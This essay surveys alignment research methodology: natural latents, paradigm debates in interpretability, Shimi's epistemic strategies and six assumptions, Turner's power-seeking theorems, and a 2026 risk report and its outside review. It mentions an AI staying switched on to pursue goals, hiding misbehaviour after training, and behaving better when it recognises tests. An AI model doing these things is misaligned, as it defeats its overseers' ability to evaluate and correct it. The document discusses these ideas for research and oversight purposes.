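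By *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth wanted to understand abstraction well enough to examine an AI's internal concepts, find a good target among them and redirect the AI's own problem-solving towards it. His main result since then concerns "natural latents". For two distant chunks of gas, X₁ and X₂, in a sealed box, a summary Λ is a natural latent if you can work it out from either chunk alone and if, once you know Λ, examining one chunk gives you no more information about the other. Temperature is roughly a natural latent. Collisions quickly scramble the details of each molecule's motion, so a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to use the same few quantities to predict the gas. Wentworth hopes that many of our concepts are natural latents and that AIs will therefore share them.

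The theory has proved hard to use. Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell spent three or four months trying to build an image editor that would change natural latents inside an image generator, so that a user could, say, move one person's head. The editor didn't work very well, and they learned little from it. At the end of 2024 Wentworth wrote that he had "largely given up" hoping that the field would soon become paradigmatic, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%.

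A year later, in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) called natural latents arguably the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far, and said he was looking for the next one. He still didn't know how to derive the laws that connect high-level quantities, and understood even less about how neural networks store what they learn about the world. He planned to keep working on foundations until very late, even if timelines were short. He thought AI could do some of the work, but that people would need enough understanding to tell real progress from slop.

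Readers of the update disagreed about how much progress Wentworth had made. One accused him of jumping from a few examples to a general theory, the mistake Francis Bacon saw in the followers of Aristotle. Another thought he had understood "some extremely toy cases a bit better", and that looking for a formula for good concepts was like looking for a formula for a strong economy. This reader guessed that at least 10,000 contributions to our understanding of concepts were on the same level. Someone who ranked Wentworth's philosophical work on alignment very highly objected strongly to that estimate.

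Five years after the forecast, Wentworth himself says the field didn't make the change he expected. This gives some support to Shimi's view that foundations take longer than people hope, but it isn't a large test. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the whole agenda has between one and ten full-time researchers, so Wentworth's approach never had close to the field's full effort.

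### Whether alignment has a paradigm in 2026

Researchers have argued about this most openly in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. Daniel Tan's *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024) uses a thought experiment from neuroscience, in which scientists study a computer chip the way they study brains, by disabling one part at a time and watching what stops working. Because people understand chips completely, we can see that this method would miss how the chip is organised. Tan fears that interpretability researchers are in the same position with neural networks, except that nobody can tell them what they are missing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that people often call the field "pre-paradigmatic" and that several of its foundational problems are unsolved.

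Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, says that mechanistic interpretability has always had a paradigm, which it inherited from computational neuroscience. Researchers in both fields assume that networks represent things and that many neurons can share one representation. They also use similar methods. One is to look for the inputs that excite a neuron most, which goes back to experiments that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published in 1959.

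Within this paradigm, Sharkey sees two waves. From about 2012 to 2021, researchers mostly studied single neurons, until they found that some respond to several unrelated things. From 2022, they used sparse dictionary learning, which splits a network's activity into many "features", each ideally with one meaning. But small dictionaries miss features, large ones break them into pieces, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. By 2025, Sharkey thought this second wave was in crisis, and he hoped that splitting up a network's parameters instead of its activity might begin the next one.

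Sharkey's history helps test Shimi's premises. A field that can't define its most basic object is a good example of one whose first paradigm doesn't suit the questions people end up asking. But the second wave reached a crisis in about three years, much faster than the decades Shimi describes. Sharkey counts the waves only as "mini paradigms", though, and the neuroscience paradigm underneath them has lasted since long before deep learning.

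Sharkey also concedes that whether the field is pre-paradigmatic depends on how you look at it, and that as a branch of machine learning it could well be. A commenter asked what he would call a field with no satisfactory paradigm for the parts that really matter, and suggested that interpretability and alignment were both "pre-good-relevant-paradigm". Sharkey is saying that researchers share assumptions, and his critics object that those assumptions aren't good enough.

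Fewer researchers now share those assumptions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes a recent split between an ambitious camp, which wants a full explanatory theory of neural networks, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants to fix particular problems. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes the pragmatic standard for displacing the ambitious one, because work survives only if it beats simpler methods on a metric, whether or not it helps anyone understand the network better. The camps therefore disagree about what counts as a solution, which a paradigm should settle.

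*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, describes three complementary paradigms in interpretability: analysing models after training, designing models to be transparent from the start, and detecting behaviours and capabilities as they begin to emerge. According to the survey, these should help one another. For instance, studying ordinary models can show designers what a more transparent one should look like. Shimi wanted something similar for alignment as a whole, but he divided research by the part of the problem it addresses, while the survey divides it by method.

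For alignment as a whole, the best candidate for a paradigm is probably the way AI companies already work. They train a model to follow written principles, test it, and improve the safeguards for the next one. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues that safeguards can evolve incrementally along with the models. This is close to a shared way of building things, and it doesn't require anyone to understand agency or settle what "well-behaved" means first. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, still fears there isn't enough time, and Wentworth's objection about gliders applies directly to this approach.

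By Shimi's definition, alignment still has no single paradigm, because researchers don't share assumptions about what would count as solving it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that high stakes and hard-to-compare frameworks can push such a field into agreeing too early. It recommends common standards for judging rival frameworks, starting with ones Kuhn thought scientists already use, such as accuracy and simplicity. It also recommends considering how much safety margin is left if the worst case turns out to be true, a standard that matters less in most sciences.

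## From kinds of progress to kinds of evidence in Shimi's later work

In October 2021, seven months after the framing, Shimi published "On Solving Problems Before They Appear". It opens with a thought experiment about curing a disease that doesn't exist yet, so you can't collect data on it or test drugs against it. Shimi thought alignment researchers were in a similar position, because they wanted to align AI at least as capable as people and nobody had built such an AI. Readers could use the framing to work out that a post was about "well-behaved", for example, but not to decide whether to believe it.

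Shimi calls a way of producing knowledge an epistemic strategy. The main one in science is to model something, predict what it will do and check the prediction. Engineers often tinker instead, trying the best solution they have, watching how it fails, fixing it and trying again. Both usually work so well that people can use them without thinking about why they work.

Experiments and tinkering lose some of their usual guarantees in alignment. To draw conclusions about a more capable system from an experiment on today's AI, you need a further argument that the two are alike in the relevant way. Tinkering needs the same argument, and if a system is dangerous enough, there might be no chance to try again.

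Shimi wanted researchers to borrow useful strategies from any field, including experimental ones, and to say which strategy they were using. He blamed a lot of bad criticism on people's failure to do this. Some critics dismissed conceptual work because it looked strange next to ordinary science, and others dismissed experiments simply because they used current models.

### Do most goals favour power?

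His best example starts from Nick Bostrom's argument that certain steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, help with a very wide range of goals. Alex Turner and colleagues formalized this argument mathematically. They describe a goal by the rewards it assigns to different states of the world, and make variants of it by moving the same rewards to different states. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategy for most variants of any goal involves seeking power.

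Suppose a machine can either switch itself off or stay on and choose between outcomes A, B and C. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to A, B, C and switching off, and switching off gets the highest reward in only six of them. In the other 18, the machine does best by staying on.

Shimi compares this to smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng invented to explain why the simplex algorithm is fast in practice even though its running time grows exponentially on some contrived inputs. The algorithm solves problems such as finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. Complexity theorists would normally judge it by its worst case, max T(x) over all inputs, where T(x) is the number of steps it takes on input x. Spielman and Teng add a little random noise to each input, average the running time over the noise and then take the worst case.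 This gives max E[T(x + σg)], where g is the noise and σ sets its size. If the slow inputs are rare and surrounded by fast ones, the noise almost always turns a slow input into a fast one, so the smoothed running time is low.

In Shimi's reading, goals take the place of inputs, and the spikes are the rare goals that give an AI no reason to seek power. Thin spikes are good for a programmer but bad for someone aligning an AI, who would like to land on one. Bostrom and Turner don't claim that every goal gives an AI a reason to seek power, or that they know how people choose goals for AI systems.

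A critic could therefore attack their argument by claiming either that developers aim for the spikes when they choose goals, or that they choose from a much smaller set of goals, in which the spikes are wider. For Turner's version, Shimi suggests counting only small rearrangements of a goal instead of all of them.

That last suggestion points to a weakness in the comparison. Spielman and Teng's noise is small, but moving rewards around can change a goal completely. Suppose switching off is worth 10 and A, B and C are worth 1, 2 and 3. Switching off remains the best option if you change every reward by up to 1, so this goal isn't a thin spike. Staying on becomes the best option only if you give the 10 to another outcome, which is a big change. Turner's theorems are good evidence that harmless goals are a minority, but much weaker evidence that a developer who aimed for one would narrowly miss.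 How large training errors are in real AI systems is a separate question.

Shimi also borrowed from computer science to defend Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops tracking what you want once you optimize it hard enough. Some people object that human values keep changing, so there is nothing fixed for a measure to track. He replied that a fixed target should be easier to hit than a moving one, so a proof that the easier task is hopeless would also apply to the harder one. He admitted that people dispute whether the moving target is harder. *Epistemic Cookbook for Alignment* collects this post with four later ones, in which he examines the strategies behind other people's work.

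### Six assumptions that may fail

By June 2022 Shimi was at Conjecture. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (Shimi, 2022) lists ordinary assumptions of science and engineering that might not hold for alignment. "Epistemological vigilance" means habitually stating and questioning the assumptions behind your theories and experiments. The phrase comes from the French philosopher Gaston Bachelard, by way of the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and two colleagues. As an example of carelessness, Shimi describes asking children to sort their play activities into three categories chosen in advance, then treating the result as a "validation" of the categories. The 2021 reviews of Forum posts, which also used three categories chosen in advance, had much the same weakness.

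His six assumptions are:

- Boundedness: the problem has limits that people can estimate. A bridge designer knows roughly how much weight to expect. Shimi knew of no limit on how much an AI might change the world, except the laws of physics.
- Direct access: researchers can experiment on the thing they are studying. Geologists and archaeologists often can't, and in 2022 alignment researchers couldn't either.
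- Iteration: people can safely fail and try again. Parts of the Apollo rockets broke all the time, and engineers tested and fixed them until they stopped breaking. A powerful misaligned AI might cause a catastrophe on the first try.
- Relaxed ergodicity: you can estimate what a system will do later by averaging over what it could do now. This works for gas in a box. It would be a bad way to predict a game between chess masters, who steer towards positions that random moves almost never reach, and Shimi expects a powerful AI to steer the world in a similar way.
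- Closedness: researchers can study the problem in isolation. Attackers can sometimes break a secure code by measuring a chip's power consumption, which the code's mathematical description leaves out. An AI might also exploit something its designers left out.
- Newtonian response: a push has a predictable effect, even if you don't know much about what is inside. When doctors block some of a cancer's signalling pathways, the cancer may adapt and use the others. An AI that developers train not to misbehave might similarly learn to hide its misbehaviour.

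Shimi says that none of these problems is unique to alignment, but that alignment is distinctive in having all of them together. They also make each other worse. If nobody can put a limit on the damage from a failed first attempt, iteration isn't safe. Researchers then can't wait for the dangerous system to exist before studying it, so they have to do much of their work without direct access to it. Failures of closedness and of Newtonian response both undermine relaxed ergodicity, because they give the future more ways to differ from the present.

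The dependence also works in the other direction. If someone could show that an AI's abilities were limited enough, iteration would be safe, and direct access would follow. Shimi accepts this route if people either find a realistic limit or enforce one. Assuming a limit because it makes the problem easier is "not an argument, just a wish".

One commenter objected to the premise that the world had not yet seen such powerful optimization, meaning the pursuit of a goal by reshaping the world. The commenter argued that engineers have already optimized the world to an extreme degree, and that it's far from certain that a superintelligence could do things people can't. Another reader replied that speed would be enough. If an AI took a year or two to work out something that people would need a century to invent and defend against, it wouldn't help that people would have worked it out eventually.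 The reply is strong if AI progress is that fast, but it makes a claim about method depend on a forecast.

Another reader found the list hard to follow because it wasn't clear who held the assumptions. This reader suggested naming the problems directly, as in "lack of direct access". Shimi asked researchers only to consider whether each assumption holds. Conjecture went further in an appendix and predicted that all six assumptions would fail by default.

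### Refine

Shimi's main attempt to put pluralism into practice was Refine, a three-month programme for conceptual researchers, who work mostly on ideas and arguments. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) explains that newcomers usually learned from established researchers and absorbed their way of seeing the problem, while those who worked alone got almost no feedback. Many newcomers also believed, wrongly in Shimi's view, that they first had to read all the earlier literature or master mathematics and philosophy.

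He modelled Refine on programmes for startup companies. Participants spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how alignment researchers know things. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, got feedback and wrote up the results. Shimi mentored them himself because he hoped that a generalist would pass on fewer assumptions. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the first group of five, who met from August to October 2022 in France and London. Several established researchers, including John Wentworth and Evan Hubinger, agreed to judge at least some of the work.

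In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi scored the programme zero out of five on its goal of producing researchers with radically different agendas. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing ones. A third was still developing an agenda. Of the other two, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the other had found a need for more training. Together, the five had published about 25 posts, and all said they would highly recommend the programme.

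Shimi partly blamed his recruitment. He had advertised mostly in effective altruist and rationalist communities, so he was unlikely to attract linguists or sociologists. He also regretted spending so much of the programme on epistemological vigilance and another of his own ideas, when participants needed exercises and a tour of existing research. This suggests that a generalist mentor can pass on assumptions too.

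He decided not to run it again. Doing it properly would have taken more work, and SERI MATS, which trains newcomers under established researchers, was already doing well. He had also come to doubt the goal, because training people to find new approaches leaves the hard question of what to do about alignment to the next generation, and he thought he had a plan for tackling it himself.

Refine suggests that keeping established mentors away from people who already read the same websites isn't enough to produce variety. But it had five participants and no comparison group, and three months is very little time to develop an original agenda, so it doesn't show that a field with many approaches is a bad idea.

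### Methodological therapy

Shimi's plan depended on Conjecture's epistemology team, which was made up of Shimi, Lucas Teixeira and Daniel Clothiaux. They interviewed Wentworth, Hubinger, Abram Demski and others about what slowed their research. *Methodological Therapy* (Shimi, 2022) reports that interviewees most often mentioned running experiments, followed by formalizing intuitions, fitting separate insights together and proving theorems.

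The team asked whether researchers needed to do these things at all, not just how to help them do them faster, and for each one, found a historical case of someone who managed without it. Einstein, for instance, worked out relativity from known physical laws without new experiments, and Faraday discovered the main principles of electromagnetism without formal mathematics. Complexity theorists had gathered evidence that P and NP are different classes without a proof.

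The team used the term "cached methodology" for a research habit so familiar that the researcher no longer sees it as a choice. For example, someone who thinks experiments are only for testing hypotheses may never run one just to explore. As therapy, the team proposed talking to researchers about what they wanted to learn and which habits they were following, then looking through history for alternatives. Shimi warned that replacing a habit without understanding its value could slow people down. The team planned to start with Conjecture's interpretability researchers and the participants in Refine.

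The historical cases are weaker support than they look because they show that a few exceptionally successful people could skip a step, but not how many others skipped it and went wrong. Shimi included a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky about this problem. The team also admitted that it had not yet clearly explained how its work would help alignment. The agenda was still a plan, with no example yet of a researcher who had benefited from it.

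### What Shimi kept from the framing

Throughout this work, Shimi still held, as he had in March 2021, that researchers should state their assumptions and that the field needs several approaches. But he dropped most of the original structure. He no longer sorted research into defining, exploring and solving, or asked what each project meant by "AIs" and "well-behaved". In March he had admired complexity theory because readers could easily see where its results fit. By October he was more interested in how complexity theorists find evidence when they can't prove what they want.

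Bachelard also took over much of Kuhn's earlier role. Bachelard thought that science progresses by exposing and reshaping hidden assumptions, and Shimi noted that this overlaps with Kuhn's idea of revolutions. He joked that French philosophers weren't excited by Kuhn's book because the idea had been in their university courses for over 50 years.

Shimi leaves the framing out of his own account of his work. In July 2022 he divided research into mosaics, whose pieces fit a structure planned in advance, and palimpsests, in which the researcher keeps rewriting earlier attempts, much as medieval monks reused manuscripts. He classed Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality as a mosaic and Paul Christiano's blog posts as a palimpsest. Steve Byrnes objected to being called a mosaic-maker, and Shimi changed the label. Shimi thought he had made himself miserable by aiming for mosaics when palimpsests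 suited him better.

Shimi listed his ideas that people around him used most: epistemic strategies, epistemological vigilance, productive mistakes (failed approaches that others can build on) and unbounded atomic optimization (an AI changing the world with no known limit and no chance for people to interrupt it). He didn't mention the framing. It looks like one of his mosaics, because it offered a complete structure for the field before anyone had tried it.

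The epistemology team was still active in November 2022, but it's unclear what happened to it after that. Shimi later wrote a blog called *For Methods*, whose name is a reply to Feyerabend's book *Against Method*. In an essay there, *A Methodologist's Apology*, he says he doesn't study methodology full-time. He agrees with Feyerabend that no simple method covers all of science, but still hopes for a theory of why methods work.

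His current answer is that methods exploit regularities in the world. Most cooking doesn't depend on exact proportions, so a cook can do without scales, but a baker probably needs them. On this view, the six assumptions are regularities that engineers usually rely on and alignment researchers may not have. Shimi also says in the essay that alignment has made "next to no progress in ten years".

### Direct access in 2026

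The assumption about direct access has changed most since 2022. AI companies can now run experiments on the same models whose risks they are assessing, so researchers are no longer studying a problem that doesn't exist. But they still can't test a future model or be sure that a model behaves the same way outside a test.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on both direct and indirect evidence. For example, it claims that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the models in question, and its tests of those models. The last two concern the models themselves, but the first two require the kind of argument from similarity that Shimi described in 2021.

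Anthropic also lists reasons for doubt that correspond closely to ways Shimi's assumptions could fail. A model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would violate relaxed ergodicity. Models might also recognize tests more often than Anthropic thinks. If they behave better when they do, their response isn't Newtonian, and more tests of the same kind won't solve the problem.

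Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low"; its previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case for the rating. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

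Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, without direct access to the models for this purpose. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR says that there were no redactions and that none of the conclusions changed.

METR has therefore learned more from experiments on real models about what the models can do than about whether they are aligned. In Shimi's terms, METR's agreement rests mostly on boundedness. That basis is legitimate because Anthropic has tried to measure the limit rather than just assuming one. But people have to measure it again for each new model, and the main reason for calling the risk low might not apply to a more capable model, even if it got the same results on every alignment test.
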